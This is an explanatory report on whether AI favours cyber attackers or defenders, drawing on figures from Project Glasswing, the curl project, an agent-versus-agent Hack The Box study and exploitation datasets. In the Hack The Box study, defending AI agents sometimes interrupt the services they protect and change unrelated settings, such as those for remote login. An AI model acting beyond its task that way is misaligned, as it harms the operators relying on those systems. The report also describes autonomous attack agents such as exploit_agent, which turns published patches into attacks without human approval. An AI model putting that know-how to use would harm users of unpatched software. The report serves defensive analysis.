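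The token-spending argument fits this second possibility best. If both sides find flaws in the same order, the attacker can use only those it reaches after the defender has stopped. A slight difference in the total each side spends searching a system therefore decides whether it is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought in 2019 that highly optimised search tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would favour defenders.

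Attackers and defenders now often use the same few AI models, which makes them more likely to find the same flaws. But a model can produce different answers each time it runs, and people can direct it to different parts of a program. Researchers could measure the overlap by having separate teams search the same code with the same model and comparing what they find. The overlap matters as much as total spending, and a defender who doesn't know it can't tell how many tokens are enough.

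The argument also assumes that tokens are what limits each side, but doubling either side's tokens need not double what it gets done. A software maker that spends heavily on finding flaws still has to write fixes, test that they don't break anything and persuade customers to install them. Golden Gate Institute notes that a phishing gang, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, also has to find targets, use the stolen passwords and launder the money, and that speeding up one step may only shift the bottleneck to another.

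### The arguments on both sides

Lohn reviewed the literature on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and collected nine arguments for each side. The columns below are separate lists, so arguments in the same row are not responses to each other.

| Advantages of defenders | Advantages of attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the systems that attackers must enter | One success is enough |
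| They can limit damage and recover | They choose whom to attack |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose when to attack |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They choose what to steal or break |
| An attacker has to get past every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| They outnumber attackers and share information | Defenders have to keep their systems running |
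| Attacks take time | Defenders face more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk escalation | Defenders repeat the same mistakes in many programs |
| Most attacks are illegitimate | Many systems depend on a few shared components |

For each argument, Lohn asked how AI might strengthen or weaken it. He concluded that the field has too many parts for a single answer, and he calls his individual assessments preliminary.

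The defenders' fourth advantage concerns computing power most directly. Someone who has broken into a company's network has to run AI on the company's own machines or send data out to a model elsewhere, and either can reveal the intrusion. The company can scan a gigabyte of its own software without that risk, so defenders may be able to use far more capable models than intruders in this part of a conflict. Lohn notes that this doesn't apply to finding flaws in open-source software, which anyone can download and search in private.

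AI might also reduce the advantage that makers of commercial software have because they can read its source code, the program as people wrote it. Outsiders usually have only the version that computers run and must work backwards from it, a slow process called reverse engineering. Lohn lists reverse engineering among the tasks that AI could make much faster. If it does, outsiders would be able to search closed programs nearly as well as open ones.

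Defenders' greater wealth helps them less because attackers can adopt new tools faster and tolerate more failures. A bank may need months to approve a new AI tool, and it can't let that tool shut down suspicious programs if it might also shut down the cash machines. A criminal can try a tool the day it appears and put up with its failures. Golden Gate Institute thinks this is why rapid change generally helps attackers until things settle down, which they may never do. It gives the hypothetical example of a shop that tests a new AI defence for ten months, switches it on in November and finds that it mistakes the Christmas rush for an attack.

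Defenders could also use computing power to write software together with a mathematical proof that it does what it should, as programmers sometimes can now. Lohn points out that even a superhuman AI could not break such software directly, though it could attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the reliability of the hardware. If AI made these proofs easy to produce, defenders could stop racing attackers to find flaws in the parts of a system that the proofs cover.

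### One AI model on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested how AI agents perform when attackers and defenders have equal resources. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. In each, two teams received identical Linux machines with deliberate weaknesses and had 15 minutes to break into each other's machine while protecting their own.

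Each team had one AI agent to attack and another to defend, all running Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The defending agent had full administrator access to its own machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. The matches produced 46 results, one for each team.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
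| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept its services fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

Defenders fixed flaws significantly more often than attackers broke in (p = 0.019). But fixing one flaw is a weak test of defence, because the attacker can use another. Defenders also often interrupted the services they were protecting, and some changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When Balassone and colleagues required defenders to keep everything running, the defenders' success rate was no longer significantly different from the attackers'.

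They take this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. That is reasonable, but their data do not show that the two sides are equal. The difference in success rates between breaking in and fixing a flaw without interrupting service could be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 points in the attackers'. The two tasks also differ, and the difficulty of each depends on the machines Hack The Box supplied.

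The results are only weak evidence about token spending. The second team used 27 per cent fewer input tokens overall, yet won 9 of the 11 matches that had a winner. The sample is small enough that chance could explain this, and only three of the wins came from capturing the opponent's data. In most of the others, the winner was the team that kept its services running better.

Balassone and colleagues report other limits. People sometimes had to step in when the agents got stuck, and 15 minutes was often too short for an attack with several stages. They tested one model on one operating system, and they could not add matches because Hack The Box closed the competition in June 2025. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and they recommend that defenders adopt it. They also did not vary how much computing power the teams had, so the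 study cannot show whether more would favour attackers or defenders.

### Whether defenders really have more

The Golden Gate Institute says, without giving figures, that people spend considerably more on cyberdefence than on cyberattack. It concludes that tools for systematic work, such as automated searches for flaws, tend to favour defenders. Lohn agrees that defenders have larger budgets, but in earlier work he and his colleagues found that cost estimates for offensive operations varied by a factor of a million.

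Total spending by all defenders would be a poor guide to the contest over any one program. Security budgets pay for network protection, staff training and password systems as well as searches for flaws. Much of the money also protects large companies that already have good defences, and attackers can choose other targets. The ratio in the 1,000-flaw model is between the effort an attacker puts into one program and the effort anyone puts into defending it. The defender's share may be very large for a popular web browser but close to zero for a small clinic's booking system.

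Defenders can close part of this gap by pooling their effort. If one company finds a flaw in a shared component and its maker fixes it, everyone who installs the fix benefits, including people who contributed nothing. Antivirus companies use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the others. Attackers can share too, but Lohn notes that defenders read the same forums and collect the same tools, so an attacker who shares a method risks making it ineffective. This is a reason to think that the same total effort helps defenders more than attackers, at least for widely used software.

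### Who pays for volunteers, hospitals and small firms

A thorough search for flaws is much easier to afford when many people use the program. A $100,000 search would cost one cent per user for a program with 10 million users, but $1,000 per clinic for a program that serves 100 clinics. The clinics' supplier may decide not to pay. Golden Gate Institute expects specialised and custom-made software to have more flaws for this reason, although criminals also have less reason to study a program that few people use. The danger is greatest when a valuable target depends on such software.

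Open-source software has the opposite problem. It can have millions of users, none of whom pays the volunteers who maintain it. Companies with an interest in the software have filled some of the gap, as Google's Project Zero does by looking for flaws in widely used programs. But a company can give volunteers free AI tokens more easily than it can give them more time, and somebody still has to judge whether each reported flaw is real and each proposed fix is safe.

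Hospitals and small firms mostly buy their software, so they depend on how much their suppliers spend on securing it. They spend their own money on configuring systems, installing fixes and detecting intruders. AI could help them with this work more than it helps rich companies, because it can supply expertise they could not hire. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations might become harder to attack than large ones, since they have fewer systems for an attacker to probe. A hospital would still need money to replace old machines and someone with the authority to act on the AI's advice.

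A government could pay for searches for security flaws in the software that hospitals and water companies use. This might be cheaper than helping each organisation separately, because the results would help every user. An AI company could also donate computing power. Either approach would put defensive effort into software that gets very little of it from the market.

### Stolen accounts, open models and state budgets

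Attackers do not always pay for their own computing power. Someone who steals the login to a company's AI account can spend that company's money and get around the checks that AI developers make on new customers. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 and the defender has $30,000, the three-to-one advantage in the table above. If the attacker steals access worth another $50,000, it has twice the defender's resources, and the peak number of usable flaws rises from about 105 to about 385. AI providers can cut off a stolen account once they notice. Lohn points out that they can keep records of what users do, but warns that this may be impractical when there are very many users.

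Open-weight models change the ratio differently, by making each unit of effort cheaper, by a factor of about 45 in one of AISI's price comparisons. If both sides switch, both can search more, and defenders eventually gain from the extra searching. If attackers switch and a cautious hospital supplier keeps paying the higher price, the supplier needs about 45 times the attackers' budget at that price difference to match their effort. Open models do help small defenders by letting them search private code on their own machines without sending it to anyone.

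The assumption that attackers are poor does not hold for states. They have large teams and can work on one target for years, and Lohn thinks they could keep an advantage in offensive AI by combining general models with classified tools and data. A water company with a bigger budget than any criminal gang would still be weaker than a state, and no plausible increase in its spending would change that.

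However, extra computing power may change less for states than for other attackers. An expert consulted by Golden Gate Institute said that states already attack infrastructure successfully at little cost, and are held back by a lack of intelligence about their targets. Fear of retaliation also restrains them. The bigger change could come from small nations and groups that currently lack the skill, some of which may have little to lose. Their budgets would be modest, so richer defenders could outspend them, provided someone was paying to protect the particular system they attacked.

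## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 suspected flaws that its models had found in open-source software, and it knew of fixes for 629.

### From a suspected flaw to a fix

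Carlini and colleagues describe a search that runs almost without people. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain one. To avoid reporting the same flaw hundreds of times, separate copies work on different files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to check for possible flaws and writes up what it finds. A final copy throws out reports that are wrong or trivial. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

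Somebody must then confirm that the flaw is real. Memory errors occur when a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. They are easy to confirm because a standard tool detects them as the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all 112 were real. Other findings need more judgement. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the company hired six outside security firms to help. Their staff reproduce each problem, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code.

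The reviewers also judge how severe each flaw is, which tells maintainers what to fix first. The models are less reliable at judging severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent of these real, but only 62.4 per cent high or critical. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude put 91.5 per cent of the findings in the top two grades, while the maintainers put only 51.3 per cent in those grades.

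Finally, the maintainers write, test and release a fix. In May, Anthropic said they took two weeks on average to fix a flaw of high or critical severity, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. AI can draft fixes, with mixed results. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a file-transfer program whose code runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that some of the drafts Anthropic sent him in November were almost exactly right, but that more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

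Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than volunteer-run projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer that a flaw was real or wait for the volunteer to have time to fix it.

### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source work. The May figures below cover flaws of every severity. They come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

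| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports that maintainers received | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |

Most of the reports reached maintainers without an outside review, some because the maintainers had asked for every report. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to work through the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. They won't fix all of these, because some describe problems that hardly matter.

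As of May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three explanations. Most of the reports were recent, and its policy gave maintainers 90 days before it published details. It was probably missing some fixes, because maintainers do not always announce them. The people doing the work were also overloaded. The 90 days ran out for all the May reports in August, which makes the first explanation much weaker. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of all the flaws reported by then. Some of those reports may have been duplicates, which Anthropic later stopped counting.

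In October, Anthropic put more emphasis on the shortage of reviewers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It responded with OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and judge the results themselves, which moves the bottleneck from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

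The open-source totals leave out what Anthropic's partners found in their own software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and the company believes the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check this, and the count does not show how many of the flaws the partners fixed.

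### The critics

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not back up with details. Anthropic argues that publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of many findings in a public ledger, so once the details come out, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that Anthropic has not altered them. The fingerprints will eventually show whether Anthropic had the findings it claimed, but they give critics little to examine in the meantime.

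Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed Glasswing since its launch. In September, he compared Anthropic's claim of 26,153 findings and 421 fixes with the ledger, which showed only 202 findings as fixed. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the number of fixes in the ledger had risen by just 15, to 217. Over the same period, Anthropic's own count of fixes rose by 208, to 629.

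Timing probably explains part of the gap, because Anthropic names the affected program only when a finding's disclosure window closes, usually weeks after a fix comes out. Garrity's complaint that the records don't reconcile is fair. But "15 fixes in two months" counts ledger entries, and Anthropic's other total suggests that maintainers fixed many more.

Garrity also asks how Anthropic can claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real, up from about 91 per cent in May, when about 1,650 ledger entries turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate covers all findings that the outside firms confirmed, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The rate therefore shows that the models rarely report flaws that don't exist, but it doesn't measure how often they find something new that deserves a maintainer's time.

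Curl shows how large that difference can be. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 reports of security flaws. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. They found that following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described. So 41 reports, or 91 per cent, described a real problem, close to the rate Anthropic claims for its reviewed findings, but only 11 per cent described a security flaw. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the second figure.

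Stenberg says the invented AI-written reports that used to waste his time have almost disappeared since the spring, and that a flood of accurate ones is harder to manage. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) describes how the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. In late October, they began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping others would help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, so the flood of reports has already led one careful project to accept a little more risk for its users.

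VulnCheck also argues that the flaws found through Glasswing may not matter much to attackers. It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws (known as CVEs) to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them. That is consistent with most of the flaws being minor, but also with the programme having worked, since maintainers fixed many of them before attackers knew they existed.

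### Whether flaws run out

Glasswing could close the window for software only if searching eventually leaves attackers with few flaws to find. Older research gave some reason to hope for this. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found that people reported flaws in its original code less and less often. Google engineers estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

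But such studies can only count flaws that someone found. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found dates from 1998 and went unnoticed throughout the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Age also gives less protection when people keep changing the code. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became dangerous in 2010, when a programmer reorganised the code around it.

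A better way to judge how many flaws remain is to see how often two searchers find the same one. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way: they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m in common, the estimated total is:

**total = n₁ × n₂ / m**

If two teams each find 100 flaws and 20 of them are the same, the estimated total is 500. If only six are the same, the estimate rises to about 1,700. Researchers have disagreed about the real overlap. Ablon and Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 per cent of a secret stock of zero-days each year. In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent for a larger set of publicly reported flaws.

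Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer assumes other people are unlikely to find the flaws it finds, because different models can increasingly find the same ones. From January 2027, the company will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, even if no fix exists. Google's Project Zero will cut its own deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

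More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates, which Anthropic defines as flaws that match another of its own findings, even though it sends its copies of the model to different files to avoid them. A model therefore often finds the same flaws again, which suggests that the number it can find is limited, and that an attacker using the same model would find many of the flaws a defender finds. VulnCheck's Garrity misreads these duplicates as flaws that someone else found first. Garrity's better evidence that outsiders found flaws first is 18 published flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

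The fish method counts only flaws the searchers can find, and a stronger model can find more. For example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, which implies fewer than 28 for the older model. Most of the 112 bugs that Anthropic sent Mozilla were presumably ordinary bugs. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* adds that 271 was more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

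The second search found far more than the first, in a browser that Mozilla had just repaired. This also counts against Schneier's claim that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and two results are too few to show a trend. To learn whether Firefox is running out of flaws, Mozilla would need to search it repeatedly with the same model at the same cost and see whether it finds fewer flaws each time.

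Stronger models can also make known flaws more dangerous. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found in Firefox 147 into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times with the same flaws. A maintainer who correctly rated one of them as hard to exploit in February might have needed to revise that rating by April.

Severe flaws may run out long before minor ones do. Curl is nearly 30 years old, and Stenberg counts 81 flaws confirmed in 2026 so far, roughly a third of all those in its history. Yet when curl fixed 22 in a single October release, only one was high severity, and the project had published just two other high-severity flaws since 2021. Stenberg says AI models keep finding strange combinations of options that cause trouble but that nobody would use. The combinations are almost endless, so the number of minor flaws could keep growing for years without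 helping attackers much.

### What happened with fuzzing

Carlini and colleagues base their prediction that AI will "eventually" favour defenders on the history of fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. When people first used fuzzers on a large scale, some worried that attackers would find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues say this happened. Today, though, fuzzers are an essential defensive tool, and OSS-Fuzz uses them to test important open-source software. Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on OSS-Fuzz.

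Fuzzers are a good comparison for AI in several ways. They are cheap and available to everyone, as strong AI models are becoming. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did because they could run them continuously on their own code and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Nothing about AI prevents defenders from doing the same.

The comparison with fuzzers is less reassuring about the transition. A fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, but turning that crash into an attack used to take a skilled person. Mythos Preview can often do both, so an attacker with a similar model needs much less expertise than one with a fuzzer. AI also gives defenders less certainty than a fuzzer does. A crash is clear evidence of a bug, whereas curl's maintainers had to argue over whether each of the 45 reports described a security problem.

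Fuzzing also did not find every flaw. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed its 16-year-old flaw. Fuzzing made software harder to attack until a better way of searching came along, so the precedent supports a long-run advantage for defenders but does not show that the advantage becomes permanent. It is also only one case, and it does not show when defenders would gain that advantage.

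### Removing whole kinds of flaw

Defenders would not have to find and fix certain kinds of flaw one at a time if programmers wrote code in which those flaws cannot occur. Memory errors are the obvious candidate. In C, an older language still used for operating systems and browsers, a program can copy 50 characters into a space meant for 32 and overwrite whatever comes next. In Rust, a newer "memory-safe" language, the tool that translates code for the computer rejects many such mistakes, and the running program stops when it encounters others.

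The benefit of memory-safe languages varies a great deal from program to program. About seven in ten of the 95 catalogue entries that Anthropic listed publicly in November were memory errors. That share is probably inflated, because Anthropic looked mainly for memory errors, which are easy to verify. Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 flaws in curl, or 17 per cent. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 as Google began writing most new Android code in memory-safe languages. Google rewrote little of the old code, leaving it to become safer with age.

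AI has made rewriting software cheap. In November 2026, someone published a Rust version of curl written by AI agents and claimed to have spent $8,600 on it. A single security audit can easily cost a company more than that. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks.

Stenberg is amused by the rewrite but unconvinced. He points out that the agents had years of public curl code to learn from, detailed documentation and thousands of tests to check their work against. Most old software has much less of this. While the agents worked, curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and the copy has none of those fixes. Someone would have to keep making such repairs for decades, and users would have to trust that person enough to switch. So AI has reduced the work of writing the replacement far more than the work of maintaining it.

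Rust's protections also have gaps, because programs that deal directly with hardware must sometimes switch them off. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a section where they were off, in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, but it could not turn the error into a working attack.

Formal verification can rule out a wider range of mistakes than rewriting code in a memory-safe language such as Rust. It means writing a program together with a proof that the code meets a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do for every possible input. A small, well-tested program checks each step of the proof. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, which would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website. Rewriting wolfSSL in Rust would not have removed the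 flaw, because the mistake was in how the library checked certificates and did not involve memory, but a proof that the library accepts only genuine certificates would have prevented it.

The obstacle has been labour. The best-known verified operating-system core, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C, and its creators spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof and the tools for it. AI is well suited to this work because the checker rejects wrong proofs automatically, so a model can make thousands of attempts without a person reading any of them. But someone still has to write the specification, and a proof of the wrong specification gives false confidence. For a program like curl, whose behaviour has grown out of decades of user requests, writing the specification could be the hardest part. How much work it would take to verify a program of that size remains uncertain.

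Scanning code before release spares users from having to install a fix, and it asks the least of programmers, who can keep their language and habits. Searching all of OpenBSD cost about as much as a used car, so checking a change of a few hundred lines should cost very little. Anthropic sells tools that review each change and has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts. Companies that write their own software have the most to gain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported at the end of November that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 problems in its own systems, compared with the 629 fixes it could count in other people's.

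### Flawed code that AI writes

AI is also adding new flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, 89 tasks in which a programmer could easily make a security mistake. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. In 2025 Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a similar test on more than 100 models and found a known kind of flaw in 45 per cent of the code they wrote. Both tests used tasks in which security mistakes were likely, so ordinary code should contain fewer flaws. The models of late 2026 are also much better at programming than those in either test.

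The volume of code matters as much as its quality. Suppose AI halves the number of flaws per line, but programmers publish three times as many lines. They would then release one and a half times as many flaws as before. If they also used AI to scan the code before release and caught two-thirds of its flaws, they would release half as many as they originally did.

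## Getting fixes installed before attackers use the flaws

Once a software maker publishes a fix, every organisation that runs the program still has to install it. Someone has to notice the announcement, find the affected machines, test the new version, schedule downtime, and check that the update worked. A phone may update itself overnight. A hospital with 3,000 computers and a dozen suppliers may take months, and attackers can use the flaw until it finishes.

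Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the few lines that changed usually show where the mistake was. If the new version rejects any name longer than 64 characters, the old one probably mishandled long names. An attacker can then write an input that triggers the mistake and try it on machines that haven't been updated. Security specialists call a publicly known flaw an n-day.

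AI speeds up turning a patch into an attack more than it speeds up installing the patch. A model can read the changed lines, write an attack and test it on a spare machine within hours, and the attacker loses little if an attempt fails. Defenders spend much of their time waiting for permission, for a supplier or for a night when the system can go down. Suppose attackers used to need three weeks to build an attack and now need four hours, while a company that took 43 days to patch now takes 36. The company is now exposed for almost 36 days instead of 22, even though it patches faster.

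### PaperCut and PHP2Shell

PaperCut makes software that manages office printers. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes an AI-assisted campaign against its users that the security firm GreyNoise investigated in September 2026. Four days after PaperCut published a security advisory in August, an attacker began building and testing attacks, and broke into the first real victim's system less than four hours later. GreyNoise eventually identified at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

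An organisation that acted on the advisory within four days would have been safe from this attacker. The attacker gained control of the whole Windows network at only 12 of the organisations GreyNoise identified, and a firewall that filters web requests stopped at least one attempt.

Nobody could have patched PHP before the earliest attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and its developers disclosed the flaws in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the first known attempts after disclosure came 19 minutes later, and that Amazon had detected one attempt four days before disclosure. These were attempts, so they don't show how many sites attackers entered.

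Attackers are also automating the work of turning a fix into an attack. In November, Google's threat researchers described a system called exploit_agent, which they found on an exposed server along with stolen data. Its operators had configured it to compare code before and after a patch, write an attack and run it without a person approving each step. Google did not show that all of the system's attacks worked, and much AI-written attack code doesn't. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that the most common reason his team at VulnCheck rejects a repository is that it contains no attack code.

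### Why measures of attackers' speed disagree

Most of the figures that people quote come from four datasets. VulnCheck's appears in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses the list of flaws with confirmed attacks maintained by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, combines CISA's list with VulnCheck's, as its *Methodology* explains. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) reproduces a series from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google.

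| Dataset | Flaws counted | Period measured | Result in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws with first evidence of attack in the period, whatever their age | Catalogue entry to first evidence | Median 120 in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| CISA's list | All 1,732 flaws on it | Catalogue entry to CISA's listing | Median 242 |
| Zero Day Clock | Exploited flaws, grouped by the year in their catalogue number | Catalogue entry to earliest sign of exploitation | Median 771 for 2018, 0 for 2025 |
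| Mandiant | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Release of the fix to first attack | Average 63 in 2018–19, minus 7 in 2025 |

Mandiant's average can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists. If attackers use one flaw 61 days before its fix and three others 11 days after theirs, the average is minus 7 days. An organisation that installs every fix within a week would still be in time for three of the four.

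The Zero Day Clock's grouping exaggerates its fall from 771 days to 0. A flaw from 2018 has had eight years to attract its first attack, while a flaw from 2025 has had less than two, so only fast attacks can appear in the recent figures. This effect is strong in Heaton's data, where 562 of 1,732 flaws reached CISA's list within 30 days of publication. Following each flaw for only those 30 days gives a median of a week or less, and following each for a year gives a median of no more than a month. The full median is 242 days. These medians differ because of how long the flaws were followed, not because attackers behaved differently.

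The dashboard's dates are a second source of distortion. *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a blog post by someone who works on the competing database VulnDB, points out that a catalogue entry often appears after a flaw has become public, so an attack between the two dates looks like a zero-day. The dashboard showed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. One chart on the dashboard's newer version follows every year's flaws for the same 90 days, which removes the first distortion. The dashboard's well-known forecast that the average time to exploitation will fall to one minute in 2027 came from the older method and deserves little weight.

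VulnCheck's median is the most useful of these for judging whether attackers are speeding up, because it includes old flaws. But if software makers publish many more flaws, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers will be new, and the median age at first attack will fall even if attackers work no faster.

The fall from 120 to 80 days seems to come from flaws that attackers first use a month or more after publication, rather than from the fastest attacks. Garrity found that attackers had used 23 per cent of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent in 2025. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years. Quicker patching would help most with the later attacks, since the fix already exists.

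### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers publish. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws with first evidence of attack in a given period by the number published in that period. This ratio peaked at 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. Clubic (2026), a French technology site, reported in November that it remained about 1.4 per cent. As of July, attackers had used a similar share of the flaws that people found with AI, 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck traced.

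Attacks can increase greatly even when a percentage holds steady. Clubic reports 1,363 newly exploited flaws out of more than 100,000 published since January. VulnCheck had recorded 495 by the end of June and 884 in all of 2025. About 870 were added in the four and a half months after June, or more than 190 a month, compared with 83 a month in the first half of the year. Some may be older attacks documented late, but the July conclusion that early exploitation was holding steady now looks out of date.

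The percentage also depends on who issues catalogue numbers. More organisations are allowed to issue them than a few years ago, so the number of published flaws grows partly for administrative reasons. For this reason, the Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other.

Google's figures are far smaller because it counts only flaws that were both new and under attack in the same period. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google recorded 141 such flaws in the first eight months of 2026, 0.23 per cent of those disclosed, and 127 in all of 2025.

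Zero-days account for less than half of the increase in exploited flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days among them rose from 8 to 11. N-days therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, and without that month their 2026 average would be nine or ten, only slightly above the previous year's. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into attacks, which fits these numbers.

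Most attacks involve older flaws that Google's count leaves out. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports that n-days made up over 80 per cent of the flaws exploited in the past four years. In Heaton's count, 45 per cent of flaws reached CISA's list more than a year after publication, and a quarter took more than three and a half years.

### How long organisations take to patch

The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach study found that the median time to patch flaws on CISA's list had risen from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Attackers had entered through a software flaw in 31 per cent of the breaches studied. Tenable, which sells security software, contributed data to the study. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds that the median organisation had about 50 per cent more critical flaws to deal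 with than a year earlier, which may be why patching slowed.

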